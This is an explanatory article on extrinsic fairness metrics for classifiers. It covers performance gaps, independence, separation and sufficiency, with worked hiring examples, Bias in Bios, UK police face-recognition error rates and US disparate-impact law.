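# Extrinsic fairness metrics for classifiers: performance gaps, independence, separation and sufficiency

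## Classifiers, groups and the counts behind every metric

An extrinsic fairness metric measures bias in a model's outputs on a task, such as whom it shortlists for a job or which posts it deletes. An evaluator runs the model on people whose group membership is recorded, counts the outcomes for each group and compares them. An intrinsic metric instead measures bias in the numbers the model uses internally to represent words or people, without reference to a task. Extrinsic metrics fall into two families. The first measures performance gaps, which are differences between groups in how well the model works. The second tests three statistical criteria called independence, separation and sufficiency. For a model that answers yes or no, metrics in both families are calculated from the same four counts per group.

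Hiring is the standard example and now a common application. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. The lawsuit is a proposed class action against Workday, which makes human resources software, and a federal judge let most of it go ahead in June 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday denies the claims and says its technology uses only job qualifications and no protected traits. Even if that is true, whether it settles the matter depends on how classifiers work.

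### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that uses what we can observe about a case to guess something we cannot. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the standard textbook on the subject by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses X for the observed features, Y for the unknown true label and Ŷ for the label the classifier predicts. For a CV filter, X is the text of the CV, Y is whether the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ is whether the filter passes the CV on to a recruiter. Both labels are 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative".

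Most classifiers compute a number, the score R, and answer yes when it is above a cut-off called the threshold. A natural choice of score is the probability that Y = 1 given the features, but any number that ranks people will do. For example, body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and predicting that everyone with an index above 30 is at risk of diabetes gives a crude classifier. When the score is a true probability and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a threshold of one half is best because it gives the fewest errors. If a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no, the threshold should be higher.

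A "positive" label isn't necessarily a desirable one. In hiring, the positive label is the one people want, but in loan default prediction it is usually default, so a false positive is a creditworthy person whom the lender turns down. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion. It helps to check which outcome is labeled positive before reading any table of error rates.

The true label can be unreliable too. The formal set-up assumes that the prediction cannot change the outcome, but in practice it often can. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in, and the student stays. In hiring, Y is hard to obtain. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that earlier studies treated human ratings or past hires as the truth, though human recruiters make mistakes and have biases. They instead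 constructed CVs so that they knew which of two was better. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a base CV that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made a weaker version by deleting some required qualifications at random, and a stronger one by adding some of the preferred qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better CV in 96% of pairs. This is a clever substitute for Y, but a ranking of two documents doesn't record how anyone performed in the job.

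### Groups

The variable A records which group a person belongs to. The groups of interest are socially salient and have historically been treated badly without justification. US law protects several such categories, including race, sex, religion and disability status. A can combine several attributes, so one value might stand for Black women. Barocas and colleagues caution that combining attributes in one variable is formally convenient but does not capture intersectionality, the particular disadvantages that people in several protected categories may face.

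Keeping A from the classifier, which is roughly Workday's reply, does not in general prevent discrimination. A typical dataset has many features that each correlate slightly with group membership, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct the group with high accuracy. A classifier that would have used A then uses these features instead and makes essentially the same decisions. The plaintiffs in the Workday case make this argument under disability law, saying that gaps in an employment history can act as a proxy for illness or disability. Since the absence of A from the inputs is only weak evidence that a classifier does not discriminate, the evaluator has to examine the outputs group by group, which requires A even when the classifier does not receive it.

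### Where the word "extrinsic" comes from

The term "extrinsic" comes from research on natural language processing, where it originally had nothing to do with fairness. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, included "intrinsic or extrinsic" among the questions to ask when designing any test of a language system. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives the usual example of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. An intrinsic evaluation checks whether the parses are correct. An extrinsic evaluation puts the parser inside a larger application, such as a question-answering system, and measures whether the application improves.

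*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) extended the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to bias. In that paper, intrinsic metrics apply to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that locate each word in a space. The best-known, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close male and female words lie to words about, for instance, career and family. Extrinsic metrics measure how differently an application performs for different groups. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) defines both formally. An extrinsic metric is a function of the inputs, the true labels, the model's output probabilities and the protected attribute, while an intrinsic metric is a function of only the internal representation and the protected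 attribute.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed since Sparck Jones. Her example was a program that sorts texts into categories. She counted comparing its choices with independently assigned categories as an intrinsic test, and measuring how often recipients threw its output away as an extrinsic one. In the fairness literature, comparing a classifier's choices with true labels counts as extrinsic. Large language models have also blurred the distinction. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) consider a test that reads off the probability that a model continues "accountant is" with a male or a female word. This looks intrinsic, but letting the model write thousands of continuations and counting the words looks extrinsic, and the two procedures converge on the same number. The distinction is somewhat clearer for a classifier that makes a definite decision about a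 person.

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) divide extrinsic metrics into two kinds. "Extrinsic performance" metrics need true labels, because they measure how often the model is right for each group. "Extrinsic prediction" metrics use only the model's predictions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is an audit of the second kind. It presented language models with 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. If scores differ systematically within pairs, the name is the reason, so the test doesn't require knowing which applicants are qualified. Without that knowledge, though, it cannot show how often the models overlook good candidates.

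Orgad and Belinkov use a CV filter to argue for task-based measures in general. If the filter passes a larger share of qualified men than of qualified women, qualified women lose interviews that equally qualified men get. Now suppose a WEAT-style test finds that male names are closer to career words, and female names to family words, in the model's embedding space. That may be objectionable, but its consequences for any applicant are unclear, and whether it predicts unequal treatment is a separate empirical question. Orgad and Belinkov nevertheless found that about a third of the 36 papers on gender bias they reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) links intrinsic bias to the reinforcement of stereotypes and extrinsic bias to unequal allocation of jobs or credit. Orgad and Belinkov think the division is less strict, since a task-based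 metric can also detect demeaning portrayals.

### The four cells

Set the true label against the predicted label and every person falls into one of four cells.

| | Classifier says positive (Ŷ = 1) | Classifier says negative (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (Y = 1) | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Truly negative (Y = 0) | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

For the CV filter, a false negative is a qualified applicant it rejects, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant it lets through. Fairness metrics require a separate table for each group. Dividing the counts in each table gives six rates, where n is the number of people in the group.

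| Rate | From the cells | As a probability | For the CV filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | (TP + FN) / n | P(Y = 1) | Share of applicants who are qualified |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | P(Ŷ = 1) | Share of applicants who pass |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | Share of the qualified who pass |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | Share of the unqualified who pass |
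| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) | Share of those who pass who are qualified |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | P(Y = 0 given Ŷ = 0) | Share of the rejected who are unqualified |

What distinguishes these rates is the denominator. TPR and FPR divide by a row of the four-cell table: they start from what people are and ask what the classifier did with them. Precision and negative predictive value divide by a column, so they start from the classifier's decision and ask what the people turned out to be. TPR and precision even share a numerator, which makes them easy to mix up. (TPR also goes by the name of recall, and precision by that of positive predictive value.)

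Accuracy, the share of people the classifier gets right, is (TP + TN) / n. It is the most familiar metric but often the least informative. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts for each person that they will not have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is almost always right because such accidents are rare, but it is useless for assessing anyone's risk.

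### One classifier, two groups

As an example, a CV filter screens 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A 500 people are qualified, and in group B 200 are. (On its own, the letter A still stands for the variable; "group A" is one of its two values.) The filter passes 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups. These figures determine every cell. In group B, for example, 80% of the 200 qualified people gives 160 true positives, and 20% of the 800 unqualified people gives 160 false positives.

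| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 94% |

The statistical criteria describe patterns like these in terms of independence. Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds within every group of cases that share a value of the third. Among schoolchildren in general, shoe size helps predict reading skill, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of exactly the same age it presumably doesn't, so shoe size and reading skill are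 conditionally independent given age. The notation U ⊥ V | W means "U is independent of V given W". Variables can be conditionally independent without being independent overall, as in this example, and the reverse also happens.

In the filter example, 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants pass, whichever group they come from. Once you know whether someone is qualified, knowing their group doesn't help you predict whether they pass, so Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. If you don't know whether they are qualified, their group does help, because 50% of group A passes and only 32% of group B. Group also helps you predict whether someone who passed is qualified, since 80% of those who pass in group A are qualified, compared with 50% in group B. Barocas and colleagues reduce the dozens of proposed fairness criteria to essentially three, each concerning one of these comparisons: Ŷ with A (independence),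 Ŷ with A given Y (separation), and Y with A given Ŷ (sufficiency).

The filter wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants in either group, so a qualified applicant has no ground to complain that its error rates differ by group. But half of the group B applicants it passes on to the recruiter for interview are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A. A recruiter who notices this may start to discount group B's applicants in general, including the 160 who were qualified and got an interview. Among rejected applicants, mistakes are more common for group A, where 100 of the 500 rejected were qualified, compared with 40 of the 680 in group B. For the same 2,000 people and the same decisions, an auditor who compares TPR and FPR would report no gap, while one who compares precision would report a gap of 30 percentage points.

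## Gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision

A performance gap is the rate for one group minus the rate for another. For groups a and b, the three common gaps are:

| Gap | Formula |
|---|---|
| TPR gap | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = b) |
| FPR gap | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = b) |
| Precision gap | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = a) − P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = b) |

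A gap of zero means the groups have equal rates, and the sign of a nonzero gap shows which group has the higher rate. Papers differ in which group's rate they subtract, and some report only the absolute value, so a positive gap can mean different things in different papers.

### Who a gap harms

Suppose a CV filter passes 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B. This TPR gap of 20 points harms qualified people in group B, who miss out on an interview twice as often. If unqualified applicants pass more often in group A, there is also an FPR gap, which gives that group more undeserved interviews and harms the employer and the people who would otherwise have had those slots. A precision gap harms qualified people who pass in the group with lower precision, because recruiters may trust that group's passes less.

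All this assumes that the positive label is a benefit. If it is a burden, such as an accusation of fraud, a high FPR hurts a group because more of its innocent members face an investigation. A high TPR, which benefits a group in hiring, now means that the system catches more of the group's fraudsters. Low precision is bad for a group in both settings, but it is more serious when the label is a burden, because a larger share of the people accused are innocent.

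A hate speech filter can harm people through both kinds of error. Deleting harmless posts silences the people who wrote them, which earlier research had found happening to speakers of African-American English, and missing hateful posts leaves their targets exposed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured gaps in a filter's performance on English tweets, grouped by the gender of the target. When they built the filter on fastText, a standard set of word embeddings, its precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but its TPR was 6 points lower. When they used word2vec embeddings instead, the TPR gap stayed the same, but precision was 4 points lower for men. Someone who reported only one of these gaps could have concluded that the filter favored men or that it favored women, depending on which gap they chose.

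### Face recognition in UK policing

UK police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. That test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), measured error rates by ethnicity, gender and age.

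The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was a false positive. The software gives each match a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so comparing only ethnic groups would hide that Black women account for most of the gap. The laboratory chose 0.8 because differences between groups were visible there, and did not identify it as the setting that police use.

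A false match harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly lists, rather than the person in the CCTV picture, because the person listed may become a suspect. The two usually, though not always, belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated what would happen if the people police searched for had the same demographic make-up as the people they arrest. Black women are about 1% of the people arrested, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 9% of the people wrongly listed as the best match. This estimate assumes that the real database is as evenly balanced as the laboratory's set of photographs, which is unlikely.

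The Home Office replied that trained operators and investigators check every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant demographic variation at some settings. The checks do not always work. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links this kind of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In November 2026 police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know its results were not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Differences between groups also persist in other suppliers' algorithms in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards institute, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,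 persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

### Differences, ratios and levelling down

A gap can also be expressed as a ratio of one group's rate to the other's. The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions of the same system, as they do for the laboratory's false positive rates.

| Threshold | FPR, Black volunteers | FPR, white volunteers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
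| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | about 140 |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | undefined |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | undefined |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference by a factor of seven but multiplies the ratio by about thirty. The difference is the better guide to how many people a gap affects. At 0.70, a thousand searches for Black people who are not in the database would produce 394 more false alarms than a thousand such searches for white people. The ratio compares one individual's risk with another's, but it is unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. At 0.80, the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, so I would not put much weight on the ratio of 140.

 

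Ratios also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. The ratio of these TPRs is 0.89, which looks mild. But it missed 2.1% of the Asian volunteers and 13.1% of the Black volunteers, a ratio of more than six. The difference is 11 percentage points in both cases.

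The same figures show that closing one gap can lower overall performance and open another gap. At 0.90 there are no false positives and so no FPR gap, but the overall TPR falls from 99.0% to 91.9%, and a TPR gap opens that barely existed at 0.80. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

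A gap can close without helping anyone. The CV filter passes 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B. If group A has 500 qualified applicants and the employer randomly rejects 100 of the 400 who pass, both TPRs are 60% and the gap is zero, but nobody in group B has gained an interview. Philosophers call this levelling down. The gap would also be zero if group B's rate rose to 80%, so an evaluator needs to report each group's rate alongside the gap.

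A gap can be narrowed while overall accuracy improves. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, trained a classifier to label tweets as happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in standard American English were sad, so the classifier could use dialect as a shortcut. With ordinary training, the typical TPR gap between dialects was 40 points. Adding a penalty for unequal training error between the dialects cut the gap to 11 points and raised overall accuracy from 72% to 75%, which levelling down alone could not have done.

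### Many classes

A classifier that chooses among many labels has separate gaps for each label. For an occupation classifier, the TPR gap for nurses is the share of female nurses it labels as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. The FPR gap is the share of women in other occupations it labels as nurses minus the same share for men. The precision gap is the share of women it labels as nurses who are nurses minus the same share for men.

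Researchers usually want a single number to summarize the gaps across dozens of occupations. They can add up the absolute gaps, take the root mean square (square each gap, average the squares and take the square root), report the largest gap, or calculate the correlation between the gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. Here are four invented models, with TPR gaps (women minus men) in percentage points for four occupations.

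| | 10% women | 30% women | 70% women | 90% women | Sum | Root mean square | Maximum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −20 | −10 | +10 | +20 | 60 | 15.8 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 6 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Model 3 | +20 | −20 | −20 | +20 | 80 | 20.0 | 20 | 0.00 |
| Model 4 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30.0 | 60 | 0.73 |

Models 1 and 4 have the same sum, but all of Model 4's harm is in one occupation. Its root mean square is therefore higher, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. The sum also grows with the number of classes, so it can't be used to compare a task with 28 occupations to one with four. The maximum shows the largest gap, though in practice that gap is often from a small class with a noisy estimate.

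The correlation instead measures whether the gaps follow the existing gender split. Its formula divides by the spread of the gaps, so Model 2 has the same perfect correlation as Model 1 even though its gaps are a tenth the size. The formula also subtracts the average gap, so a model could get 15 points worse for women in every occupation without changing the correlation. Model 3 has the largest sum but a correlation of zero. Orgad and colleagues report both a sum and a correlation for this reason.

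### Bias in Bios

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for this kind of measurement. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies in English, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each biography began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They took the occupation from that sentence, inferred gender from the pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

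"Bias in Bios" tested three kinds of occupation classifier. One used only which words appeared in a biography, one averaged the embeddings of those words, and one was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. All three had a lower true positive rate (TPR) for women in mostly male occupations and for men in mostly female ones. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.85 for the word-list model, 0.86 for the embeddings and 0.82 for the network.

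De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and retrained the models. The correlations fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74, but correlation is a poor measure of the size of the gaps. The gaps shrank, while accuracy stayed about the same. But large gaps remained in some occupations. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the remaining words 68% of the time, where chance was 50%. The network also gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialize in different things within an occupation.

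Orgad and colleagues later repeated the task with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and got a correlation of 0.76. Removing names and gendered words reduced it only to 0.70, but discarding biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women in the training data reduced it to 0.32.

The best-known result of *Bias in Bios* concerns what happens when a recruiter relies on such a classifier. Let π be the share of women among surgeons, and let t_w and t_m be the TPRs for female and male surgeons. Among all surgeons, a fraction π × t_w are women whom the classifier recognizes, and (1 − π) × t_m are men whom it recognizes. The share of women among its correct predictions is therefore

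π × t_w / (π × t_w + (1 − π) × t_m).

The denominator is the TPR for all surgeons, which is a weighted average of t_w and t_m. If t_w is lower than t_m, it is also lower than this average, so the whole expression is less than π. The argument works for any starting share. De-Arteaga and colleagues state it for the under-represented gender because in that case the loss worsens an existing imbalance.

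In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women, and the word-list model correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. At those rates, a group of 10,000 surgeons would include 1,460 women, of whom the model would correctly classify 796, and 8,540 men, of whom it would correctly classify 6,063. Women would make up 11.6% of the 6,859 surgeons classified correctly.

The loss depends on the ratio of the two TPRs. The number of women per man is multiplied by 54.5/71, or 0.77, and so falls from 0.171 to 0.131. If the TPRs were 78.5% and 95%, which also differ by 16.5 points, women would make up 12.4% of the correct predictions. The losses also accumulate, so if surgeons went through five filters in a row, each with TPRs of 54.5% for women and 71% for men, women would make up about 4% of those left. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap changed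 along with the share of women, and found that the imbalances grew.

The theorem covers only correct predictions. A recruiter would see everyone the model labels as a surgeon, including people from other occupations, so the share of women on the list also depends on the model's false positives. The model also predicts the job someone already has, which is easier and less consequential than judging whether they deserve the next one.

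### Muddled names

The names for these gaps vary more than their formulas. Equal TPR is usually called "equality of opportunity" or "equal opportunity", and equal precision "predictive parity". The main text of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues follows this usage, but their appendix defines "predictive parity" with the formula for equal FPR and then gives the difference in precision as its measure. The CV filter in the previous section's worked example shows that these are different quantities, because it has equal FPRs but a 30-point precision gap. Since the paper's experiments used precision, its "predictive parity" results are about precision gaps.

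"Equal opportunity" also varies in meaning. Shen and colleagues extend it to require equal TPR for every class, which is natural when there are 28 occupations. With only two classes, though, their version requires equal FPR as well as equal TPR, because the TPR of the negative class is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels negative, or 1 − FPR. Most authors call this condition equalized odds.

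## Independence, or equal selection rates

Independence ignores the true label altogether. A score satisfies it if the scores have the same distribution in every group, written R ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no classifier, that means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given A = b), for every pair of groups a and b.

An auditor can check independence with only a list of decisions and each person's group, whereas measuring gaps in TPR, FPR and precision also requires true labels. For classifiers, independence is usually called demographic parity or statistical parity. Some computer scientists call it "disparate impact", which can cause confusion because US lawyers use that term for a legal doctrine.

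Two groups can have equal selection rates even if different numbers of people are selected from each. If 1,000 men and 100 women apply for loans, a bank that approves 300 of the men and 30 of the women satisfies independence because it approves 30% of each group. Women make up one in eleven of the applicants and one in eleven of the borrowers. In general, selection rates are equal exactly when each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the applicants.

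### Thresholds

If a score is independent of group, so is any decision that applies one threshold to everyone, because the same share of each group scores above that threshold. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. A threshold of 60 selects 40% of each group. A threshold of 60 for group A and 50 for group B selects 40% of A and 50% of B, so separate thresholds can make selection rates unequal even when the score is independent of group.

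A score can give equal selection rates at one cut-off and still depend on group. Suppose half of group A scores 90 and half scores 10, while half of group B scores 55 and half scores 45. A cut-off of 50 selects half of each group, but a cut-off of 60 selects half of group A and nobody from group B. An employer who passes an audit and then raises the cut-off may no longer select the groups at equal rates.

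When the groups' scores differ, separate thresholds are a simple way to equalize selection rates. The CV filter from the worked example passes 50% of group A and 32% of group B. If it ranks applicants by a score, the employer can lower group B's threshold until 50% of that group passes too. The usual objection is that two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group.

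Developers can also intervene before or during training. If they transform the features to remove all information about group, any classifier that uses only those features satisfies independence. They can instead add independence as a constraint during training, which can preserve the most accuracy but requires access to the training data. Barocas and colleagues think this mathematical convenience is one reason so many papers use independence.

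### Relaxations

Exact equality is rare in real data, so evaluators usually allow some slack, written ε. There are three common ways to do this.

| Relaxation | Condition | Value for the CV filter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted difference | The selection rates differ by at most ε | 18 percentage points |
| Minimum ratio | The lower rate divided by the higher is at least 1 − ε | 0.64 |
| Cap on mutual information | I(A; R) is at most ε | 0.024 bits |

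As with performance gaps, the difference and the ratio can disagree when the rates are low.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. The formula is I(A; R) = H(A) + H(R) − H(A, R), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a classifier, Ŷ takes the place of R. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. With two groups of equal size, it reaches its maximum of one bit when everyone's group can be inferred from the output, as when the filter passes all of group A and none of group B. The measure handles scores with many values and any number of groups, but it doesn't show which group is worse off, and a cap on it is hard to choose. The CV filter's 0.024 bits looks negligible, though group B's selection rate is about a third lower than group A's.

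### The argument for equal selection rates

The basic argument for independence is that two groups with equal claims to a benefit should receive it at equal rates, and that the groups in question do have equal claims. Some defenders assert directly that the claims are equal. Others say that the labels that might contradict this are missing or tainted by past injustice.

Even if the first premise is true, equal rates are not enough for fairness. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Say each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, and the company hires 100 people from each. In group A it checks applicants thoroughly, and 90 of the 100 hires are qualified. In group B it picks at random, so about 50 are. The selection rate is 10% in both groups, but a qualified applicant has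 an 18% chance of a job in group A and a 10% chance in group B. Group B's hires will also perform worse on average, so the company's careless selection gives the group a bad track record.

This can happen without malice. A company that has mostly hired from group A may be better at judging applicants from that group, and a model with more training data from group A may make fewer errors there. Barocas and colleagues compare the case to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives and then replace them with white men when results are poor.

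The second premise, that the groups have equal claims, is plausible when the benefit doesn't depend on the label. If a city gives out free museum tickets by lottery, every resident has the same claim. In hiring, though, most people think being qualified strengthens an applicant's claim, and the share of qualified applicants may differ between groups. In the worked example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 200 of the 1,000 in group B. A perfect filter would pass exactly those applicants and so violate independence.

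Suppose the employer passes 50% of each group. Only 200 people in group B are qualified, so at least 300 of the 500 who pass are unqualified. However accurate the filter is, precision in group B is therefore at most 200/500, or 40%, and the FPR is at least 300/800, or 37.5%. If the employer instead passes 20% of each group, the filter must reject at least 300 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A, so that group's TPR is at most 40%. At a rate of 35%, the filter must reject at least 150 qualified people in group A and pass at least 150 unqualified people in group B.

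Independence is attractive when labels are missing because it is one of the few criteria an auditor can still measure. But a lack of data on base rates is not evidence that they are equal. Without labels, the auditor also cannot tell whether a company selects carefully in every group or carelessly in some.

One way labels can be tainted is by being wrong, for example because biased managers gave good workers in group B bad reviews. The true base rates of the groups may then be closer together than the recorded ones, and equal selection rates may be a better target than the labels suggest. But we don't know how much closer, so this is a stronger reason to distrust the recorded gap than to require exactly equal selection rates.

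The other possibility is that the labels are right but the differences behind them are unjust. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, give the example of teachers who encourage boys to study science more than equally talented girls. Equal selection rates would then compensate for an earlier wrong. They add that the intervention must not harm the group it is meant to help, and cite work showing that parity in medical treatment can cause such harm. If a disease is less common in the disadvantaged group, equal treatment rates may mean giving healthy members of that group a drug with side effects. Loans pose a similar risk, because a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a worse credit record than someone the bank turned down.

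### Comparing people with equal qualifications

Conditional statistical parity is a weaker criterion that requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect W, such as education or experience (Ŷ ⊥ A | W). It lets an employer favor applicants with more experience, provided that it selects equally experienced applicants at the same rate in every group.

The result depends heavily on the choice of W. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A have a degree and 300 of 1,000 in group B. The employer hires half of the graduates and nobody else.

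| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, graduates | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate, non-graduates | 0% | 0% |
| Selection rate, everyone | 30% | 15% |

People with the same education are hired at the same rate in both groups, yet group A gets twice as many jobs. If the work requires a degree, comparing people with the same education is more informative than comparing the groups overall. If it doesn't, the degree requirement may be how the employer discriminates, and conditioning on education would hide that discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn against conditioning on the mechanism of discrimination for this reason.

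Conditional parity can also harm the people it should protect if W is biased. In an example from Hertweck and Heitz, bank clerks are more lenient with men who repay late, so men's credit histories look better than they should. Women are then more likely to repay than men with the same recorded history. A bank that approves these women and men at the same rate satisfies conditional parity but still disadvantages the women.

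### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has used selection rates since long before machine learning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such practices can be illegal even without discriminatory intent, which is the doctrine of disparate impact. Comparing only people with the same schooling would have missed the effect of the education requirement.

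In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These contain the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the practice fails the rule. The CV filter also fails, with a ratio of 64%, even though its TPR and FPR are the same in both groups.

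The four-fifths rule is a minimum ratio with ε = 0.2, and Raghavan and Kim observe that many computer scientists use it to measure whether a tool complies with the law. It is a poor test of compliance because neither passing nor failing it determines whether a tool is legal. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count as adverse impact. A plaintiff who shows a low ratio must still show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

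### US policy since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes the same change for schools in July 2026, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate impact cases.

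The main development for hiring is a June 2026 Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The opinion calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. Under its reading, disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. Unequal selection rates could still be used as evidence, but they would rarely be enough to establish liability.

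The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was illegal discrimination. The same concern applies to an employer who equalizes selection rates with a separate threshold for each race. It applies less clearly to an employer who looks for a different test that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap. The last step of a disparate-impact case concerns such alternatives.

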